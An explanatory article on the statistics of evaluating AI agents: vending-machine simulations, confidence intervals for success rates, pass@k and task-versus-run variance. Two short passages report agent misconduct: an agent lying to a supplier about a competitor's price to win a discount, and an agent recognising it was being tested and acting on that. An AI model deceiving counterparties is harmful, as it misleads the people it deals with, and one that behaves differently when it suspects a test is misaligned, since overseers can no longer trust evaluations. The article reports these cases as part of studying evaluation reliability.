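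Under either definition, the $245 difference between Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 is far too small to show which agent is better. Astra's lead of $4,333 over Opus 5 is convincing if the figures are standard deviations, because the lead is then about four times its own standard error. If the figures are standard errors, the lead is less than twice its standard error, which leaves some doubt.

The leaderboard also lets readers switch from the ordinary mean to the geometric mean, which multiplies the five balances together and takes the fifth root. Suppose five runs end with $480, $490, $1,500, $2,500 and $6,030. Their ordinary mean is $2,200, but their geometric mean is about $1,400, much closer to the middle run, because it gives less weight to a single very high result. But if any run ends at zero, the geometric mean is also zero.

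Neither average accounts for the fees for using the model. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that a simulated year costs $810 in fees with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, which averaged $14,428 over six runs. Subtracting these fees reduces Astra's lead over GPT-6 Sol from $1,087 to $381.

Vending-Bench 2 also has a different kind of human baseline. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000 in the year. Gemini 4 Carbon's balance is about a quarter of that. The earlier baseline came from a beginner who had five hours, while the new one estimates what an expert could achieve, so the two comparisons don't show that agents beat people at running vending machines in early 2025 and have since fallen far behind. The estimate helps show how much room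 is left for improvement, but it is not a result that anyone earned in the simulation.

### AutoVend and the rule-based program

A simple computer program can also be a baseline, and it can repeat the task as often as an agent can. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five agents with such a program. Each agent ran 20 simulated vending machines in factories, offices, shopping areas, housing and campuses for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan. The machines shared one warehouse. Orders took three days to arrive, and each day's visit to a machine cost 35 yuan. Each expired item sold brought a fine of 1,000 yuan. The final score was cash plus unexpired stock, valued at cost.

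The rule-based program uses standard methods from inventory research, some of which date from 1951. It estimates demand from the past 30 days of sales, then decides how much stock to hold by weighing the cost of running out against the cost of storage and spoilage. It restocks the machines weekly, chooses products based on past sales and tests price changes to see which raise profit. It has no access to the simulation's hidden demand figures, so it has no unfair advantage over the agents.

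Each agent had three runs. Money in the table is in thousands of yuan.

| | Mean final net assets | Standard deviation | Runs that made a profit | Runs that beat the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309.35 | 34.09 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148.43 | 16.70 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133.92 | 27.20 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103.04 | 11.33 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
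| Kimi K3 | 91.52 | 41.75 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Rule-based program | 210.97 | – | Profitable | – |

All 15 agent runs made a profit, but only GPT-6.1 Sol's three runs beat the program. A company that tested only Claude Sonnet 5.5 could truthfully announce that its agent had turned 40,000 yuan into an average of 103,000 in six months. The program would have turned the same money into 211,000 without language model fees.

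Some models also varied more between runs than others. Kimi K3's standard deviation was nearly half its mean, so one run could have given a very poor idea of its usual performance. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was consistently far behind the program, with a standard deviation of only about 11% of its mean. Three runs are weak evidence for judging close contests, such as the one between GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They are stronger evidence that GPT-6.1 Sol outperforms the program, because its average was almost 100,000 yuan higher.

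All of the agents' runs used the same random seed, the number that fixes the simulation's chance events, so they are weak evidence of how the agents would cope with a different pattern of demand. Shi and colleagues did run the program with three seeds, and its results varied by only about 1%. This suggests that luck with customers matters little across 20 machines and 180 days, at least for a manager that follows fixed rules.

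Measures other than profit would have produced different winners. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted less stock than any other agent, but its machines were completely empty on a quarter of machine-days. GPT-6.1 Sol made the most money, even though it scored worst on a measure of how much profit better prices could have added.

### What makes a profit figure meaningful

The starting balance is a weak baseline because a profit may be due more to the market than to the agent. In AutoVend, even the least successful agent more than doubled its money on average, so making a profit was evidently easy in that market. Comparing the agent with a baseline that trades in the same market shows how much of the result came from the agent.

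For a fair comparison, the baseline needs the same starting money, costs, information and amount of time as the agent, and enough runs to show how much its results vary. AutoVend's program meets these conditions well, but the person in Vending-Bench had less time and only one attempt.

The baseline should also be something the owner might use. An agent that beats a program choosing products and prices at random may still be a bad purchase if ordinary stock-control software would earn more. A beginner is a reasonable baseline for deciding whether an agent should replace a new employee, but a poor one for claims about expert management. Evaluators can use several baselines if they report all of them.

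### What a simulation leaves out

The main practical advantage of a simulated shop is speed. Most runs of the original Vending-Bench took five to ten hours, while Andon Market took five months to produce part of one run. Simulations also let evaluators change one condition at a time, which Anthropic couldn't do in Project Vend. When Backlund and Petersson removed the $2 daily fee, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before and tended to wait for the next day instead of working. Five runs were sometimes too few, however. Raising the starting balance to $2,500 slightly increased sales, but the results varied too much for a firm conclusion.

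A simulation can also follow an agent long after a demonstration would have ended. In AutoVend, Shi and colleagues compared growth early in the run with growth about four months later and found that it had slowed in 13 of the 15 runs. They caution that the simulated conditions had also changed, so the agents' decisions may not have become worse. Even so, multiplying a good second month's figure by six would usually have overstated the final result.

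The drawback of simulation is that neither the demand nor the suppliers are real. In the original Vending-Bench, GPT-4o made up the figures that determine what customers buy. AutoVend has a stronger basis, since Shi and colleagues built its demand model from six months of sales at 99 real machines. When they tested the model against eight weeks of sales that they had not used to build it, it reproduced total sales to within 0.7%, but its errors for individual machines and weeks added up to 47% of sales. Assuming that each machine would repeat its recent average gave errors of 56%, so the model is a modest improvement.

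That test did not cover Shi and colleagues' assumptions about how customers respond to prices or the weather. AutoVend is therefore better evidence about which products agents stock than about whether they set good prices. An agent that learns to charge the perfect price in the simulation has fitted its prices to those assumptions, and real customers may be willing to pay more or less.

Simulated suppliers can reward behaviour that would damage a real business. Andon Labs describes a run in which Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its current supplier charged $1.00 for sodas. Claude was paying $1.35, and the current supplier had refused its request for the lower price. The new supplier matched the false price. A real wholesaler might have asked to see an invoice, or stopped trusting the agent after finding out, but the simulated profit includes the full discount.

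An agent can also recognise that it is being tested. 新智元 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 knew it was in Vending-Bench 2 and remembered from the original paper that every product had a reference price, an elasticity and a level of base sales. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customer complaints were test questions. It placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and finished twelfth with $9,628. Andon Labs attributes only part of this result to the agent's caution, since it also negotiated weakly and kept poor track of things. Its knowledge of how the simulated customers behave could even have helped it. More runs would give a more precise average for an agent that thinks it is being tested, but they would not show how it behaves when it believes the money is real.

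## What one, five or ten runs say about a success rate

Suppose an agent attempts one task several times, and each run either succeeds or fails. An evaluator can use the number of successes to calculate a range of plausible success rates, but the range is wide when there are only a few runs. An agent that succeeds in ten out of ten runs could still have a true failure rate of nearly a third.

### The binomial model and the exact interval

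The standard calculation treats each run as the toss of a biased coin, where the chance of heads is the agent's success rate. If the rate is p, the probability of exactly k successes in n runs is

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n runs succeed. For example, an agent with a 60% success rate will succeed in exactly three runs out of ten with probability 120 × 0.6³ × 0.4⁷, or about 4%.

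Statisticians call this the binomial model. It assumes that the success rate is the same in every run and that one run's result doesn't affect another's. The number n must also count every run, including any that the company didn't disclose.

An evaluator knows k and n and has to infer p from them. The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson devised in 1934, rules out rates that fit the results badly. After three successes in ten runs, it rules out a rate of 5%, which would produce three or more successes only about 1% of the time, and a rate of 70%, which would produce three or fewer about 1% of the time. The cut-off is 2.5% at each end, and the remaining rates, from 7% to 65%, form the 95% confidence interval.

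| Successes | Exact 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
| 5 of 5 | 48% to 100% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 30 of 100 | 21% to 40% |

One profitable month in a shop is one success in one run. It is good evidence against a success rate of one month in a hundred, but not against one month in thirty. More runs narrow the confidence interval slowly. The interval for 30 successes in 100 runs is about a third as wide as the interval for 3 in 10, though it takes ten times as many runs.

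The "95%" means that if evaluators used this method in many studies, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying between 7% and 65%, although people often read it that way, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out.

Counting successes also ignores how large they were. GPT-6.1 Sol beat AutoVend's rule-based program in all three runs, but the exact 95% confidence interval for its win rate starts at only 29%. The size of its lead made the evidence stronger than that interval suggests.

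### Unbroken successes and the rule of three

Surgeons face a similar problem when an operation has not yet caused a particular complication. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule of three. If none of n patients has had the complication, and n is more than 30, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/n.

The same rule applies to an agent that has not yet failed. If its true failure rate is f, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − f)^n. The upper limit is the value of f that brings this probability down to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so the upper limit is about 3/n.

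By this rule, an evaluator needs about 60 successes in a row to claim a success rate above 95%. The exact number is 59. An agent with a 95% success rate has a 5.1% chance (0.95^58) of succeeding 58 times in a row, and the chance first falls below 5% at 59, where it is 4.8%.

This calculation puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side because the evaluator is claiming only a minimum success rate. The intervals in the table split that risk between two ends, so the agent would need 72 successes in a row for its interval to start above 95%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a note on early trials of medical treatments, recommends a formula that also works for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the one-sided claim requires 90 successes in a row.

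Such a test is expensive, and good agents will often fail it. Andon Labs reports $810 in fees for a simulated year with GPT-6 Astra, so 59 runs would cost about $48,000. An agent with a true success rate of 98% would succeed in all 59 only about 30% of the time. An evaluator can support the same claim with 93 runs and at most one failure, but has to choose that plan in advance, since adding runs after a failure gives the agent a second chance to pass by luck.

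### Why the usual margin of error fails

Many evaluators use a simpler formula, the one behind the margin of error in opinion polls. They take the observed success rate, r, and add and subtract 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n), where n is the number of runs. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve, or normal distribution. Ten runs are too few to rely on this, especially when the success rate is close to 0% or 100%.

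After ten successes in ten runs, r(1 − r) is zero, so the formula gives a success rate of 100% with no uncertainty. After one success in ten, it gives an interval from −9% to 29%, although a success rate can't be negative. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults when they applied the formula to models' results on a benchmark of 20 questions about using tools.

Even when the normal interval looks sensible, it misses the true rate too often. If an agent with a true success rate of 50% is run ten times, it will have two or fewer successes, or eight or more, about 11% of the time. The normal 95% interval excludes 50% in all of those cases, so it contains the true rate only about 89% of the time.

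Adding runs doesn't steadily make the interval more reliable. For the same agent, the normal interval contains the true rate 95.1% of the time with 17 runs but only 90.4% with 18 (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001, *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*). The number of successes has to be a whole number, so a small change in the number of runs can make the interval for a fairly common result miss the true rate.

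Bowyer and colleagues used simulation to measure how often 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contain the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates at random and, for each one, generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Their benchmarks consist of many questions, each asked once, but the same arithmetic applies to one task attempted many times.

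A better formula, the Wilson interval, still uses the bell curve but calculates the spread separately for each candidate rate instead of using the observed rate. With z = 1.96, its limits are

(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on using language models to train robots, gives the Wilson interval for every possible number of successes in ten runs. The table compares three of these intervals with those from other methods. The Bayesian row assumes all success rates were equally likely beforehand.

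| Method | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2% to 58% | 30% to 90% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 11% to 60% | 31% to 83% | 72% to 100% |
| Exact | 7% to 65% | 26% to 88% | 69% to 100% |
| Bayesian | 11% to 61% | 31% to 83% | 72% to 100% |

*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) recommends the Wilson interval for agents tested with as few as three runs. Its coverage is close to 95% on average but can fall below that for particular success rates. The exact interval's coverage never falls below 95%, but the interval is usually wider than necessary. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" unless the user insists on that guarantee.

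Someone deciding whether to release an agent may well want the exact interval's guarantee. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing agents, uses that interval to prove that an agent below the required success rate will rarely pass. The agent passes only if the lower limit of its interval reaches the required rate. If that rate is 80%, ten successes in ten runs are not enough, but 17 in 17 are.

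### Bayesian intervals and their starting assumptions

A 95% Bayesian interval has a 95% probability of containing the true success rate, which is what people often want a confidence interval to mean. To calculate one, the evaluator must start with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible success rate before any runs. The results then shift probability towards the rates that make those results most likely.

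Using a uniform prior, which treats all success rates as equally likely, is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the results. After three successes in ten, the average estimate is 4/12, or 33%, and the 95% interval runs from 11% to 61%. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, such intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should, even for very small samples. The same method extends to harder problems, such as estimating the probability that one agent is better than another.

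With few runs, the prior has a large influence on the interval. After one success in one run, the uniform prior gives an interval from 16% to 99%, while the exact interval is 2.5% to 100%. The first interval is narrower mostly because of the prior, which gave rates below 16% only a 16% probability before the run.

Suppose a sceptic starts out as if they had already seen two successes in 20 runs, and an optimist as if they had seen 18 in 20. A single success, such as one profitable month, would raise the sceptic's average estimate of the success rate only from 10% to 14%. After three successes in ten new runs, the sceptic's estimate would be 17% and the optimist's 70%. If they instead saw 300 successes in 1,000 new runs, their estimates would be 30% and 31%.

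Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors so that the results, rather than the evaluator's opinions, determine the interval. That is a reasonable default, but even priors designed to be neutral can give different intervals. For ten successes in ten runs, the uniform prior gives a lower limit of 72%, while the Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, gives 78%, according to Brown and colleagues. An evaluator with good earlier evidence about an agent can include it in the prior, and should then publish the prior so that readers can try another.

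### Three of ten, then six of ten

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that it estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten runs. In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a later version of the same model had succeeded in six of ten.

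The exact intervals for the model's success rate are 7% to 65% at the first checkpoint and 26% to 88% at the second, about a month later. They overlap too much to conclude that the rate doubled. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, though, so it is better to test the difference directly.

Fisher's exact test does this by taking the nine successes in the 20 runs as given. If the two checkpoints were equally good, any nine of the 20 runs would be equally likely to be the successful ones. There are 167,960 ways to choose nine runs, and in about 37% of them one checkpoint gets at least six of the successes, so the test's p-value is 0.37. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they call a difference established, so these counts are far from enough to establish that one checkpoint is better.

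A p-value of 0.37 does not mean there is a 37% probability that the checkpoints are equally good, and it isn't evidence that they are. With uniform priors, the Bayesian calculation gives about a 90% probability that the newer checkpoint has the higher success rate. This result sounds much more encouraging than the p-value, partly because the calculation treats the two rates as unrelated beforehand, which makes a large difference between them quite likely. Two versions of one model probably have more similar rates than that. Fisher's test is also overly cautious with small samples, as Bowyer and colleagues note. The counts favour improvement, but there is a serious possibility that luck explains the difference.

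AISI would need about 42 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%. Smaller differences require far more runs. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robotics, gives a figure of about 356 runs each for distinguishing 60% from 70%.

There is other evidence that the newer checkpoint is better. AISI reports that it completed a second simulated attack in three of ten runs, whereas the earlier checkpoint had never completed it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* also distinguishes an early version of Mythos Preview from a much stronger April version, although these may not be the same two checkpoints. Such evidence can justify believing that the model improved, but the change from three to six is not enough by itself.

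The three completions in April were enough to refute the claim that no model could finish the simulation. Before then, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had each failed to finish it in ten runs. Those failures did not show that the task was beyond such models, because a model that finishes one run in ten will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time.

In April, Mythos Preview had completed three of ten runs and Opus 4.6 had completed none of ten. The p-value for that difference is 0.21, so completions alone did not establish that Mythos Preview was better. AISI also reports the average number of steps completed, which adds useful information. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. By May, Mythos Preview had six completions to Opus 4.6's none, which gave a p-value of about 0.01.

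These rates depend on the test conditions. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, and AISI expects a larger budget to improve the results. The simulated network also had no active defenders, so the interval from 7% to 65% does not apply to defended networks. Besides the success rate of a single run, evaluators report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed.

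### Why a year-long run is not 365 samples

Later steps in a long run build on earlier ones, so an agent that gets stuck halfway misses many steps for a single reason. An evaluator with only one long run therefore can't make up for the small sample by counting each step as a separate test. In AISI's test, ten runs averaging 22 of 32 steps add up to 220 completed steps out of 320. Treating these as 320 independent tests would give an exact interval of 63% to 74% for the success rate per step, which is too narrow.

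The days of a year-long run in a shop also share one history. Suppose an agent chooses its main supplier in the first week and never changes. In half of its runs it finds a good supplier and makes a profit on 90% of days, and in the other half it finds a bad one and makes a profit on only 30%. Across many runs, it makes a profit on 60% of days.

Now suppose an evaluator sees one year, with a good supplier and 330 profitable days. Treating the days as independent gives an interval of about 87% to 93%, which is narrow but far from the true average of 60%. The days were not independent, because they all depended on the same lucky choice of supplier in the first week.

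Statisticians measure this dependence with the correlation between days in the same run, written ρ. It is zero if the days are independent and one if they all turn out alike. When every pair of days has the same correlation, m days from one run give as precise an average as

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

days that each come from a different run. In the example, ρ is 0.375, so 365 days are worth fewer than three independent ones. Ten years with the same supplier would still be worth fewer than three.

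Real shops are usually less extreme, because an agent can change suppliers and customers forget a bad week. If January's decisions no longer matter by June, a year contains several fairly separate periods, and an evaluator can learn more from it. But an evaluator with only one run can't tell how much an early accident affected the rest of it, because there is no other run to compare it with. And if the question is whether the agent will end a year in profit, one profitable year counts as a single success, which gives an interval for the success rate of 2.5% to 100%.

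*Physical AI* points out that robot trials can also be correlated, because they share equipment or an operator or because the robot runs continuously. *Notes2Skills* (2026), a study of AI agents for laboratory science, sent each file to a model five times. In one session of 22 files, all the agent's answers were correct. The study based its Wilson interval, 85% to 100%, on the 22 files. Counting all 110 calls would have raised the lower limit to about 97% without testing the agent on anything new. Two weaker set-ups also gave the same answer all five times, but their answers matched the correct ones little or no better than chance.

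Starting each run afresh removes the shared history, but the runs may still share a starting point. D'Oro and colleagues recorded an agent's successful clicks and keystrokes, then had a small script repeat them without reading the screen. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks that always start in the same state, the script succeeded 71.1% of the time and the original agent 70.6%. On their own benchmark, which varies the data, appearance and opening screen, the agent succeeded 45.7% of the time and the script 6.9%. A thousand runs on OSWorld would have measured the script's success rate there very precisely, but would not have shown that it rarely succeeded from other starting points.

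## Comparing agents across many tasks

Most benchmarks contain dozens or hundreds of tasks, and leaderboards rank agents by the share of tasks each one completes. If an agent attempts each of 500 tasks only once, chance can easily move its score by two or three points, which is often more than the gap between neighbouring agents on a leaderboard. The uncertainty is larger if the score is used to estimate performance on similar tasks in general, not just the 500 in the benchmark.

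### Ten repeats of the same 500 tasks

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 software problems from open-source projects on GitHub. The agent edits a program's code, and automated tests check whether the edit solved the problem. Most papers report a score from a single run of each task. To find out how much such scores vary, Bjarnason and colleagues ran the whole benchmark ten times with each of twelve combinations of three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings, for a total of 60,000 task runs.

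The table shows six of the twelve combinations. Scores are percentages of the 500 tasks.

| Model | Scaffold | Temperature | Mean score | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4 | 1.5 | 31.6 | 37.0 |
| DeepSWE | R2E-Gym | 0 | 19.2 | 1.5 | 17.0 | 21.6 |
| Devstral 2 | R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9 | 1.5 | 32.2 | 37.0 |
| Devstral 2 | nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5 | 1.1 | 61.8 | 65.0 |
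| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9 | 1.4 | 21.4 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3 | 1.8 | 19.8 | 25.2 |

Within each of the twelve combinations, the highest and lowest scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. A developer who tested DeepSWE twice without changing anything could have measured 31.6% the first time and 37.0% the second, and reported an improvement of more than five points.

DeepSWE and Devstral 2 had nearly the same average with the R2E-Gym scaffold. If their scores follow bell curves with the averages and spreads in the table, DeepSWE would come out ahead in about 41% of comparisons using one repeat each. Even ten repeats aren't enough to show which is better. But one repeat would have been enough to show that Devstral 2 did far better with nano-agent than with R2E-Gym. The scaffolds differed in several ways. For example, nano-agent allowed up to 500 tool calls per run,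 while R2E-Gym allowed only 100.

Setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores steadier. Their standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.5 points at the recommended temperatures and from 1.0 to 1.8 at zero. A standard deviation estimated from ten scores is rough, so these figures don't show that temperature zero makes agents less stable. Two runs did stay identical for longer at temperature zero. For DeepSWE with nano-agent, the median point at which they first differed moved from the 5th token to the 56th.

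Setting the temperature to zero can also change what is being measured. DeepSWE with nano-agent averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. An evaluator who chose zero hoping to reduce noise would have scored the agent people actually use 11 percentage points too low. Devstral 2 scored about the same at both settings.

### Succeeding at least once and succeeding every time

An average of 34.4% could mean that DeepSWE solves the same third of the tasks every time, or a different third in each repeat. Evaluators distinguish these cases using pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. Both equal the ordinary success rate when k is 1, but pass@k rises and pass^k falls as k grows.

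If p is an agent's success rate on a task, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. Putting the observed success rate into these formulas gives biased results. Suppose an agent has a 50% success rate, so its true pass^2 is 25%, and an evaluator runs it twice. The observed rate will be 0% a quarter of the time, 50% half the time and 100% a quarter of the time, so its square will average 37.5%. Adding more tasks would not correct this, because the error tends to go in the same direction on each one.

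Bjarnason and colleagues use formulas that avoid the bias. For a task with c successes in m runs,

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

The fraction in the first formula is the share of possible sets of k runs that contain only failures, and the fraction in the second is the share that contain only successes. The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

If an agent succeeds in three of ten runs on a task, 21 of the 252 ways to choose five runs contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. The estimate of pass^5 is zero, because any five runs must include at least two failures.

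For DeepSWE with R2E-Gym, the success rate on one try was 34.4%, pass@5 was 52.9% and pass^5 was 15.5%. In a typical set of five runs, it would therefore solve about 16% of the tasks every time, 47% not at all, and the remaining 37% only some of the time. These figures show that the tasks differ greatly in difficulty for this agent, which solved some nearly every time and others almost never. If it had a 34.4% chance on every task, it would succeed at least once in five runs 88% of the time (1 − 0.656^5) and in all five only 0.5% of the time (0.344^5).

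Devstral 2 with nano-agent was more dependable. Its success rate was 63.5%, its pass@5 was 76.2% and its pass^5 was 49.1%, so its results were mixed on only about 27% of tasks.

The right measure depends on how someone will use the agent. A programmer can benefit from a high pass@5 if they can let the agent try five times and have good tests to identify a correct solution. Without a way to recognise the correct attempt, the extra tries are much less useful. A company that wants an agent to process every refund correctly should care more about pass^k. A fair comparison uses the same k for both agents.

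### Accuracy and reliability over two years

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, asked whether agents become more dependable as they become more capable. They tested 15 models released in the 24 months to mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding and combining information from the web in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent acts as a customer service worker, issuing refunds and changing bookings. The researchers ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were.

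To measure consistency, they calculated (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded, and averaged the results. An agent gets 1 for a task if it succeeds in all five runs, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. The overall reliability score combines consistency in results, actions and costs with measures of how well the agent copes with disruption and how accurately it judges its own success.

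Accuracy improved substantially over the two years, but reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the same instructions were reworded. Across repeated runs, agents tended to take similar kinds of actions but in a different order. Newer models' stated confidence was closer to their average success rate, but on GAIA it was no better at distinguishing their successes from their failures.

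The consistency score can hide progress, however. An agent that fails a task in all five runs gets a perfect 1 for consistency. If an improved version succeeds half the time, its consistency on that task falls, even though users would prefer it. This could be one reason smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, though Rabanser and colleagues suggest another, that larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Pass^k doesn't penalize this kind of improvement, because it gives credit only for repeated success.

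The results also call for caution because Rabanser and colleagues used only one scaffold per benchmark and had only 26 τ-bench tasks left after excluding those with known errors. But the gap between accuracy and reliability matters in practice even if its exact size is uncertain. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that completes 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if it works alone.

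### More tasks or more runs

An evaluator with a limited budget has to choose between testing more tasks and repeating the same ones. The best choice depends on how much of the variation in results comes from differences between tasks and how much comes from differences between runs of the same task.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. An agent always succeeds on 30, always fails on 30, and succeeds half the time on the other 40. Its average success rate is 50%.

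Variance, the square of the standard deviation, measures how much results vary. The between-task variance measures how far the tasks' success rates are from the average. Here, 60 tasks are 0.5 away from the average, which gives 0.25 when squared, and 40 are exactly average, so the between-task variance is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. The within-task variance measures how much the result changes when the agent repeats the same task. For a task with success rate p, it is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for the 40 uncertain tasks and zero for the other 60, so it averages 0.10 across all 100 tasks.

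If the tasks are a random sample from a large population of similar tasks, the variance of the average score from N tasks with m runs each is

(between-task variance + within-task variance / m) / N

The square root of this is the standard error. With one run per task, it is √(0.25/100), or 5.0 percentage points. With ten runs per task, it is √(0.16/100), or 4.0 points, so 900 extra runs reduce the standard error by only one point. Even an unlimited number of runs would leave it at 3.9 points, because another sample of 100 tasks might have been harder, and rerunning the same tasks doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

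If the claim is only about these 100 tasks, the between-task variance drops out of the formula because the choice of tasks adds no sampling error. Running each task more times then reduces the uncertainty a great deal.

| What the claim is about | Standard error, one run per task | Standard error, ten runs per task |
|---|---|---|
| These 100 tasks | 3.2 points | 1.0 point |
| Similar tasks in general | 5.0 points | 4.0 points |

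For a claim about similar tasks in general, running 1,000 different tasks once each would give a standard error of 1.6 points, much lower than the error from running 100 tasks ten times each. But someone has to write and check another 900 tasks, which can cost more than the runs.

These two kinds of claim correspond to what NIST's report AI 800-3 calls benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, describes results for 22 language models on three sets of questions. Many evaluators calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST, this is valid for generalized accuracy but makes benchmark accuracy look less certain than it is. In the example above, it would give a standard error of 5.0 points for benchmark accuracy, when the correct figure is 3.2. On GPQA-Diamond,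 a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An evaluator could correctly say that one model in such a pair did better on GPQA-Diamond, but it would be premature to say that it is better at science questions of that kind.

NIST recommends considering a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each language model together. This can narrow the intervals but requires more assumptions about the data. It also separates the variation between questions from the variation between repeated runs of the same question. For example, a group of language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on questions about whether an argument is logically valid. Results on the table problems varied more from question to question, while results on the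 logic questions varied more when a model answered the same question again. Repeated runs would therefore be more useful for the logic questions, and new questions would be more useful for the table problems.

The same separation is possible for DeepSWE with R2E-Gym. Its scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points over ten repeats of 500 tasks, which implies a within-task variance of about 0.11 (0.015² × 500). The total variance at a success rate of 34.4% is 0.344 × 0.656, or about 0.23, so differences between tasks account for roughly half. Averaging ten repeats reduces the standard error from 1.5 points to 0.5 for these 500 tasks, but only from 2.1 to 1.6 for similar problems in general.

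These calculations apply only to problems similar to the 500 tested. Those problems all have automated tests and are not a random sample of the work that programmers do, so even a tiny standard error wouldn't show how well an agent handles a vague request from a customer.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

When two agents attempt the same tasks, both usually score lower if the selected tasks are unusually hard. An evaluator can therefore calculate the difference between the agents' scores on each task and average the differences. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this paired comparison for language models. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) also recommends comparing results item by item, because it leaves less uncertainty than comparing two overall scores.

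Suppose agent A completes 56 of 100 tasks and agent B completes 50. A test that uses only these totals gives a p-value of about 0.4, so A's lead could easily be luck. Now suppose A completed all of B's 50 tasks and six more. If the agents were equally good, each task on which they differed would be equally likely to favour either one, and all six would favour the same agent only about 3% of the time. But if A completed 25 tasks that B failed, and B completed 19 that A failed, the p-value is about 0.45. The totals are the same in both cases, so readers can't tell which case applies unless the evaluator publishes the results for each task.

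Pairing also makes repeated runs more valuable. Suppose that, on the benchmark of 100 tasks, both agents have a between-task variance of 0.15 and a within-task variance of 0.10. Mostly the same tasks are hard for both, and their success rates have a correlation of 0.8 across tasks. The standard error of the difference between their scores, when generalizing to similar tasks, is as follows.

| Method | One run per task | Ten runs per task |
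|---|---|---|
| Treating the two scores as unrelated | 7.1 points | 5.7 points |
| Pairing the results by task | 5.1 points | 2.8 points |

With ten runs per task, pairing halves the standard error without extra runs. It helps less if the agents have different strengths, for instance if one is good at web pages and the other at databases. Because the agents' strengths differ somewhat in this example, even unlimited runs per task would leave a standard error of 2.4 points.

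Tasks can also come in clusters that share a source. SWE-bench takes its problems from a few open-source projects, including Django, a package for building websites. An agent that knows Django well tends to do well on all the Django problems, so a hundred of them are weaker evidence about programming in general than a hundred problems from different projects.

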